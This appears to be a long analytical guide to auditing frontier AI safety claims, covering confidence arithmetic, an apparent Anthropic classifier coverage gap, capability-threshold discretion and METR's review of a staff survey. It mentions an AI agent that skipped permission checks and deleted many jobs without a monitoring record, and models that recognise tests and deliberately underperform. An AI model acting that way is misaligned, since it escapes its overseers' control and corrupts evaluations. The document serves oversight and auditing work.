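3. **Choose signposts**, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing. Discussion of a working bypass on a public forum would be one.
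4. **Choose shaping actions**, which help keep the assumption true. The developer could pay outsiders to report bypasses.
5. **Choose hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure. The developer could build a way to withdraw the model from new customers within an hour.

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual from 2009, gives four steps. Analysts first write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list down to the premises the conclusion needs and note what information would undermine each one.

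The manual's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. A common theory was that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. In fact, a man and a 17-year-old boy, both Black, carried out the attacks from a blue car. Only the assumption about military training fully held, since the man was an Army veteran. The mistake about the van was especially harmful because it affected which vehicles people looked for.

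The search for unstated premises is the most valuable part of the check for an auditor, because a developer has usually thought about the premises it wrote down. Assumption-Based Planning adds the signposts, which matter because a risk report can stay in force for months after testing ends.

### How doubts add up

Several individually reasonable judgments can make a weak argument if the conclusion needs all of them. Say it needs $n$ claims, and a reviewer's confidence in them is $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$. If the claims are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other more or less likely to fail, the *product rule* gives the confidence in the whole:

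$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Independence is often a poor assumption. The *sum-of-doubts* rule avoids it by adding up the chances of failure:

$$P \geq 1 - \big[(1 - p_1) + (1 - p_2) + \cdots + (1 - p_n)\big]$$

This works because the argument fails only if at least one claim fails, and the chance of that is never greater than the sum of the claims' separate chances of failing. The result is a minimum because the sum counts twice any case in which two claims fail together. Confidence in the whole argument also cannot exceed confidence in its weakest claim, whether or not the claims are independent.

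In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to part of a published template for a safety case on cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three premises: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and staff take the model offline within one more. Four further premises are that the evidence for these claims and the step from them to the conclusion are sound, which makes seven components. The researchers found that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in every component.

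Both rules confirm the figure:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952 \qquad\qquad 1 - 7 \times 0.007 = 0.951$$

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum-of-doubts inequality holds without it. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims like these, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

Now suppose a reviewer is only 80% confident in one of the seven and leaves the other six at 99.3%:

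$$0.993^6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.767 \qquad\qquad 1 - 6 \times 0.007 - 0.2 = 0.758$$

Overall confidence falls from about 95% to about 76%. Since it also can't exceed 80%, the answer lies between 76% and 80% however the claims depend on each other. Making the other six components certain would add at most about four percentage points, so the developer should focus on the weak one.

The sum-of-doubts rule is much less informative when there are many large doubts. Barrett and colleagues also tried illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% for the seven components. The product rule gave 17%, while the sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. The 17% measures how well the argument supports the claim, which could be true for reasons the argument leaves out. It therefore does not mean that the developer would probably miss its seven-day deadline.

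A second argument can strengthen a weak component. Suppose each argument has an 80% chance of being sound and either would be enough. The benefit of adding the second then depends on how often both fail together.

| When the original argument fails, the new one also fails | Confidence in the component | Confidence in the whole (product rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time, so the two are independent | 96% | 92% |
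| 50% of the time | 90% | 86% |
| Always | 80% | 77% |

Two sets of exam questions would be near the bottom of the table if a model could recognise both as tests and deliberately do badly. An exam paired with a study of how customers used the model would probably be nearer the top. Barrett and colleagues likewise want a developer that combines two lines of support to explain why the two lines rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. Without that explanation, a reviewer should be reluctant to give much credit for the second line.

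### Deciding which doubts to investigate first

Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes a way to keep track of doubts. The writer of a safety case assigns a level of confidence to a claim, examines doubts and missing assumptions in a separate branch, and then adjusts the confidence based on their combined significance. A reviewer with a long list of doubts still has to decide which to examine first.

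Barrett and colleagues would start with any doubt that challenges the logic of the argument, because no amount of evidence can rescue a conclusion that does not follow. Next come doubts that would force a major redesign of the system or the argument, since a redesign could make other work obsolete. They score the rest by how likely each doubt is to prove correct, how much overall confidence would rise if someone refuted it, and how much effort it would take to settle. With equal weights, the formula is

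$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{likelihood} + \text{impact}}{\text{effort}}$$

Their example compares two doubts about the seven-day claim, using made-up values.

| Doubt | Likelihood | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cyberattacks of new types went undetected for many weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Decision-makers under pressure to keep the system online have ignored shutdown protocols | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

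Refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the monitoring claim from 60% to 85%, which would raise the total from 17% to 25% under the product rule.

The three factors are sensible, but adding likelihood to impact is questionable. A doubt that is 90% likely to be correct, takes 0.6 units of effort and has no impact would score 1.5 and go to the top of the list. The researchers notice that impact is about ten times smaller than likelihood in their example, and advise teams to check how much the weights affect the order. A simpler solution is to multiply likelihood by impact before dividing by effort. The doubt about detection then scores 0.10, the doubt about shutdown about 0.02, and the doubt with no impact zero.

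### Whether to trust the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made the main objection to this kind of arithmetic in *Safety Science* in 2017. They examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. By altering the proponents' own examples, they showed that every technique could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually defended a technique with one case where the answer looked reasonable, rather than with experiments or historical studies. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether a critical system was safe to use.

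Averaging confidence across claims and multiplying it can both easily give implausible results. Suppose a system has ten hazards, and engineers are 99% confident that they have controlled nine of them but have done nothing about the tenth. Averaging would give 89% confidence that the system is safe. Under the product rule, if a reviewer is 95% confident in a claim, then splits it into ten parts and is 95% confident in each, the total drops to 60%. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case with more claims tends to get a lower figure even when it is only more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor could raise the figure by hand to compensate, but that adds another judgment to a calculation meant to summarise judgments.

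The usual reply is that the numbers can still help to rank doubts, even if nobody should believe the totals. The product rule gives this some support, because changing one component multiplies the total by the same factor whatever the other components are. Raising the detection estimate from 60% to 85% multiplies the total by about 1.42, while raising the shutdown estimate from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. The doubt about detection therefore affects the total more than the doubt about shutdown, even if the remaining five numbers are badly wrong.

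The ranking still depends on the estimates for the two components. If confidence in the shutdown claim began at 50% instead of 80%, raising it to 90% would multiply the total by 1.8, and that doubt would have more impact. A reviewer should try the plausible range for each component and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same. The arithmetic seems worth doing for this purpose, but the totals are a poor basis for approving a model. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such valuations mainly for less critical systems.

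### The contractor traffic

For the eleven months to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors. This case is a good test of these methods because the company later described what had gone wrong and revised its rating. The gap was on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, mostly while free to ask what they liked. The gap was caused by a flag meant only for internal use, which disabled both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught.

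Anthropic published its February risk report during this period. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assumption that the classifiers covered everyone they needed to cover was therefore mostly unstated, but at least five of the report's claims depended on it.

| Claim in February | What happened on the contractor traffic |
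|---|---|
| Users get access without classifiers only after manual vetting | Outside vendors did the vetting, and many could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers |
| Periods when the classifiers are down will be rare | They were off for eleven months |
| An attacker is unlikely to exploit a trusted user's exemption, partly because Anthropic monitors those users | An attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and the flag had disabled the logging |
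| Regular tests check that the classifiers work consistently on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service | A test sent without the internal-use flag would still have passed |
| Anthropic meets its own recommended standard for the industry | The argument relied on the claims above |

The number of contractors makes the vetting claim look especially weak. Apart from a product for US government users with security clearances, the largest exemption in the February report allowed up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, and a few hundred people held the others. The contractors outnumbered all of these users by nearly five to one.

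Coverage is easy to overlook because another number can include it implicitly. The invented developer assumed that safeguards stop 99% of attempts. If they stop 99% of the attempts that reach them, but 5% of attempts use a route with no safeguards, the share that gets through rises from 1% to about 6%. The developer's estimate then rises from 0.005 to 0.03 extra attacks a year, which is over the limit.

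Reversing the assumption also shows that two of Anthropic's arguments are connected. The company worried less about brief conversations because it expected an amateur to need help over weeks or months. It admitted in February that it had no confident view on this, but argued that the classifiers would still block brief requests if it was wrong. The contractor traffic lacked that fallback, so the conclusion there depended on the company's uncertain belief about brief conversations.

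Anthropic later relied on the same belief when it judged that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had potential for both harmless and harmful use.

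The transcript search is better evidence than the February report had, because it covered what people asked. Its strength depends on how often Sonnet 5 would miss a dangerous conversation, especially a disguised one. The argument from short conversations is more open to dispute. Mowshowitz thinks a single exchange could substantially help an attacker stuck on one particular problem. A reviewer who agreed would put more weight on the search and want to know Sonnet 5's error rate.

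Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The rating therefore depended on coverage. The larger decision seems not to have depended on it, since the company again concluded in August that its continued AI development passed a cost-benefit test. Outsiders can't tell how far the estimate moved, because the ratings aren't numerical.

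An auditor in February could have looked for this problem without knowing about the flag. The key assumptions check covers unstated premises, and one of them was that Anthropic knew every route by which outsiders reached its models. The auditor could have requested a list of those routes, with evidence that the classifiers ran on each. A count of flagged requests for each route would also have been a useful signpost, because it would have been zero for the feedback platforms even though contractors there were deliberately trying to elicit dangerous answers.

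Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind seem more likely, which weakens other claims that depend on coverage. ai.rud.is describes one such gap in the monitoring of the company's own staff. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused it to launch further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. It found out about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

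## Discretion in capability thresholds and safety frameworks

People use judgment when they write a capability threshold, turn it into tests, interpret the results and revise the wording. The release decision therefore still depends on judgment, even though the developer writes the threshold before the model exists. When a conclusion depends on ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor needs to know how much room the wording left for a different finding.

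### Four decisions in one threshold

Suppose the invented developer promises extra safeguards for any model that "significantly helps novices" make a biological weapon. The developer chose this threshold, and could have picked trained chemists instead of novices, or any help instead of significant help. It next has to turn the words into a test, perhaps by deciding that "significantly" means a gain of at least 10 percentage points in its trial of 40 people. Someone then has to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The trial found a gain of only 5 points, but its groups were too small to show whether the true gain is below 10. Someone may also be able to raise the threshold to 20 points, or release the model anyway because a competitor already sells a similar one.

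An auditor should ask who makes each decision, because a strict threshold does little to constrain decisions if the person who applies it can also rewrite it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the officer also makes the final determination on how a new model affects the company's risk assessment. One person therefore helps interpret, apply and revise the thresholds, although only the board can approve a revision.

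Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section names no committee or officer.

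### What the current thresholds let anyone measure

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Footnotes specify that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that the specialists it would otherwise need to recruit number in the hundreds. They also describe a weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An auditor could check whether the people in a trial resembled that team, and whether a control group used only older models.

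"Functionally substitute" is much harder to test. The threshold covers the whole process from design to dissemination. Nobody can run that process as an experiment, so the evidence always covers only parts of it. A model might match a specialist at designing an agent but miss an error that the specialist would have caught. Anthropic then has to decide how much each part of the specialist's work matters, and the footnotes don't settle that.

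The threshold for automated AI research looks more mathematical. Anthropic would consider it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. To explain doubling, the company imagines a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

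$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Someone who took "double" to mean twice nine would look for an 18-fold scaleup and declare the threshold crossed far too early. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing, and its own example can show why. Say automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power still only triples. Algorithms then improve ninefold in a year, and the total is 3 × 9, or 27. Because scaleups multiply, the right way to compare the two rates is by their logarithms:

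$$\frac{\ln 27}{\ln 9} = 1.5$$

Progress is only one and a half times as fast as before. To reach 81 without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, the equivalent of three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. AI could therefore double the speed of algorithmic research at Anthropic without the company reaching its threshold.

Anthropic can read its computing power from its own records and estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing old and new training methods. It can't measure the baseline, because one of its comparisons is with the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. It also has to judge how much of any speedup came from automation and how much from hiring or more computing power, and part of its evidence has come from a survey of its own staff. In July the company clarified that steady or slowing progress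 would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. AI could therefore come to do most of the research without the threshold being crossed.

The number two is also a choice. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, which includes achieving a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

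OpenAI promises "thresholds we can measure" in its *Preparedness Framework*, and its Critical threshold for cybersecurity comes closer to that than most. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Testers can check whether an exploit works and use logs to check whether anyone helped. But if a model breaks into six of 40 well-defended systems, someone still has to decide whether six is "many". In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026),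 from November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

Google DeepMind's critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats covers models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A trial can measure how much a model helps such actors, but not how much harm would result. Suppose a model adds one chance in a thousand per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. One assessor might call the expected harm severe because the attack would kill so many people, while another might disagree because the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The threshold doesn't include a figure that would resolve the disagreement. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

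The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may soon become dangerous. If a model reaches one but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every model triggers is useless. An auditor should still find out how often staff have moved the threshold, and whether they moved it before or after seeing the results.

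### What the wording requires, requests or permits

*Affordance analysis* is a way of working out how much a policy binds the people who wrote it. The analyst goes through the text and asks which actions it requires, encourages, permits or forbids. The vocabulary comes from the sociologist Jenny Davis, who used it to describe how objects affect behaviour. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate rules it out. Applied to a few phrases from Anthropic's current policy, the method gives results like these:

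| Wording | Strength |
|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Demand |
| "We will work toward a practice of seeking" public external review | Request |
| "We would strongly consider pausing" to make models safer | Permission |
| "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the recommendations for the whole industry | No obligation |

Coggins and colleagues (2025) applied the method to OpenAI's policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They found that the policy requests evaluation of three kinds of risk (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but doesn't demand any. The policy deprioritises 21 of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.

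The figure of 21 out of 24 is less damning than it sounds, because the repository includes problems such as discrimination and pollution, which a policy on catastrophic misuse was not meant to cover. The missing requirement is more serious, because an auditor cannot report a breach of a rule that doesn't exist. But an analysis of a policy's wording can't show how the company behaves. OpenAI did evaluate its later models, and in August 2026 it acted on the results before they were conclusive.

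Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps come from choices rather than a lack of known methods.

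The low scores on thresholds matter most for an audit of judgment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on giving thresholds in numbers. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

The grades depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, which lets readers dispute them, but they graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, which covered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the third-placed company. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, when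 it removed its promise to pause unilaterally if necessary.

### Burden of proof and the Mythos 5 finding

Two assessors can agree on all the evidence about a model and still put it on opposite sides of a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above the threshold. A cautious developer might treat the model as above it until evidence brings $p$ under, for example, 5%, while a permissive one might treat it as below until evidence brings $p$ over 95%. They make the same decision when $p$ is 2% or 98%, but at 40% only the cautious developer adds safeguards. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the cutoff under the earlier expected-cost formula is about 9%, much closer to the cautious rule.

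Anthropic seems to have applied different burdens of proof in the same system card. For help with known weapons, it wrote that it would put Mythos 5 above the threshold by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, it concluded that the model was below the threshold but "near the border", and said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a plant biology exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model had made up for the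 missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

With only six teams, the result is modest evidence that the model erased the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge no longer mattered, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. If each specialist team were twice as likely as each generalist team to take first place, and then second, generalists would take both places one time in twelve. On those assumptions, the likelihood ratio is 2.4. Because every team had the model, the exercise also couldn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

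On the other side, Anthropic cited Mythos 5's weakness at coming up with new ideas and its poor strategic judgment. The model sometimes carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic also gave two general reasons for discounting the good results. AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and getting the best science out of them takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts. The second reason is not very reassuring here, because the threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could probably meet those requirements.

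Despite the finding, Anthropic added new classifiers to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, to restrict frontier biology research, and limited the unrestricted version to vetted users. Security against theft is a bigger concern. Anthropic kept its existing controls and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted capabilities. It recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security once a model crosses the threshold, but it hasn't committed to following that recommendation itself, so a different finding might not have changed its security.

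OpenAI took the cautious approach with its model Astra in August 2026. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, tightened its security controls and paused internal work that did not yet meet them. About three and a half weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. But the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin.

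Even then, OpenAI had some discretion. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version did not yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with a commitment to "halt further development" at that level, but in August the company paused only some activities. Whether it was obliged to halt fully depends partly on whether a model counts as having reached the threshold when OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it has. A framework should settle that question before such a case arises.

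Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer criticise the confidence behind such findings in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that presents its contributors' own views. They argue that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may find ways to get better performance from the model and a capable model may deliberately do badly. A developer who treats a low score as an upper bound will therefore miss dangers. They also inserted words that the companies had left out into sentences from several frameworks. For example, they changed Google DeepMind's wording about models reaching a critical level to models "assessed as" reaching one.

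Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from early 2025 and before, and Anthropic was much more open about its uncertainty in the Mythos 5 system card. But Collman and colleagues' request for probabilities still applies, because "near the border" could mean a 20% or a 45% chance of being above the threshold, and a reader who knew which could apply a different burden of proof. Such a number would be partly a guess, but they say that sound engineering requires one even then, and that NASA regularly publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure.

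### Rewording thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold shortly before applying it to Mythos 5. The February 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current wording took effect on May 26, and the system card followed in June. The new threshold is easier to reach because damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, but harder to reach because the model has to substitute for a rare specialist instead of giving significant help.

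Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That seems to satisfy the part of the February wording about help, but it doesn't establish whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Nobody can therefore tell from the published evidence whether the new wording changed the result. Anthropic explained the revision only by saying that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". An auditor should ask the company to apply both versions to the same model and explain any difference in the results.

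Other companies have made similar changes at awkward moments. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August left them out. OpenAI once said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the company changed its policy in April 2025 so that it might release even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Such a change lets a developer waive a threshold without rewording it.

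Some revisions make a framework stricter. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's update had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds and left the cyber ones essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz also warned against relying on OpenAI's own list of changes, which was incomplete, so a reviewer has to compare the old and new texts directly. Google DeepMind's latest version added lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks, which the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called an improvement.

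Anthropic's current approach replaced detailed lists of safeguards with the idea that a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if it wants to enough. Readers then have to trust Anthropic, and he points out that the same rule would require them to trust its competitors. He acknowledges that giving a government a veto over releases, the obvious alternative, is also dangerous because the government could use it as leverage for other purposes.

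Anthropic replies that its early thresholds were crude and that fixed tests go out of date. The list of changes in its policy gives examples. The 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company later decided that the level it had chosen did not justify them. It stopped specifying tests in advance because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests.

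This is a good argument against freezing a list of tests, but a weaker one for letting a developer change the standard and apply it to a waiting model within weeks. A company could update its tests freely but delay any change to the threshold until after the next release, or apply the stricter of the old and new wordings until then. It would lose some flexibility and would sometimes add safeguards it no longer thought necessary.

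Outdated tests also make it harder to justify ruling out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Once models beat the best human scores on a test, the test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and under a cautious burden of proof the developer would need other evidence. Anthropic's recent models have passed that point on many of its automated tests of AI research, and the company no longer relies on those tests to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. For Mythos 5, it gave the most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem to them close to replacing the company's researchers.

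## The staff survey behind Anthropic's finding on automated AI research

Anthropic had relied on its staff's impressions before Mythos 5. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that the model could not automate AI research. METR then reviewed the risk report that used this finding. The two organisations have published enough detail for an outsider to follow the audit from the survey question to the verdict.

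### How the survey became the main evidence

At the time, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had tests meant to rule this out, since a model that failed short research tasks could hardly do the whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental setup. Anthropic considers a 300-fold speedup equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. The model also scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. It failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

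Once Opus 4.6 passed the tests, they could no longer show whether it could replace a researcher, who also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. So Anthropic asked its staff. The company called the resulting case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it also prepared the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so less depended on the survey.

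### Five people who first disagreed

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it run code and work through long tasks). Anthropic reported these first answers:

| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
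| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Some had given answers that were hard to reconcile with their view that the model would struggle with week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 out of 16. In its February risk report, it wrote that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, and left out the five people's initial answers.

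That summary was wrong about one person. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

Following up on contradictory answers was reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. The number of worried people could therefore fall from five but not rise. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" might have imagined a harder threshold than the company meant, and nobody asked them. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with everyone, or with a random selection from both groups.

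Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. For this one, Anthropic added people from general research and infrastructure, who were more representative but may have known less about what the model could do. Some participants had used earlier versions of the model instead of the final one.

### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately thought the chance was 1%, the result would have been 0 out of 16. If they had all thought it was 45%, the result would have been exactly the same. Even a unanimous survey could therefore establish only that each person's estimate $p_i$ lay in the range

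$$0 \leq p_i < 0.5$$

The average could also be anywhere in that range, so the survey doesn't show whether it was above or below the 9% cutoff in the earlier expected-cost example.

If Anthropic had drawn 16 people at random and none had said yes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff would say yes. A larger survey would lower that figure, but it would still only measure how many people think replacement is more likely than not. It would not show how likely they think replacement is, or whether they are right.

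Greenblatt had criticised a similar weakness in the survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's rule for that model required a majority of staff to think it could not automate a junior researcher's job, and a majority to put the productivity gain below threefold. Greenblatt objected that a model could meet both conditions and still have a large chance of being over the threshold, because if even a quarter of the staff thought it could do the job, that would be considerable evidence that it could.

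The first answers for Opus 4.6 would have passed the old rule. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought replacement unlikely, and the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%. Yet five disagreed, almost a third of the group. Anthropic set no passing mark for Opus 4.6 in advance, so it had to decide what the answers meant after seeing them. It said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many positive answers across most or all areas of its research.

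### METR's criticisms and their severity

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each problem by its effect on the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research and development is very low. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn it, and METR found none.

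| Criticism | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The report counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
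| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor |
| Following up with five people may have pushed them towards lower estimates | Minor |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor |

METR published two versions of its review. It removed the criticisms about the missing answer and the missing word "modest" from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct both. Leaving out "modest" had made the result sound slightly stronger, since people who doubted that modest improvements would be enough had not ruled out that larger ones would be.

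Staff could also see from the survey how their answers would be used. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its opening said the answers would be a main input on whether to rule that level out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it acceptable to mention the purpose but worried that this framing would nudge people towards underestimating the model. It considered the follow-up conversations a minor problem, partly because it had no sign of strong pressure in them, although it had received only summaries.

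METR doubted the staff's judgment because of its own trial of how AI affects developers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate the most anyone could get out of a model they had barely used. The survey relied on this skill because participants had to predict what three months of improvements would achieve, which they could not learn just from using the current version.

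The other two significant criticisms concern steps that would be weak even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in every other dangerous field because the company understood that field best. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. For example, Anthropic could have compared AI with human experts in several fields, or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work.

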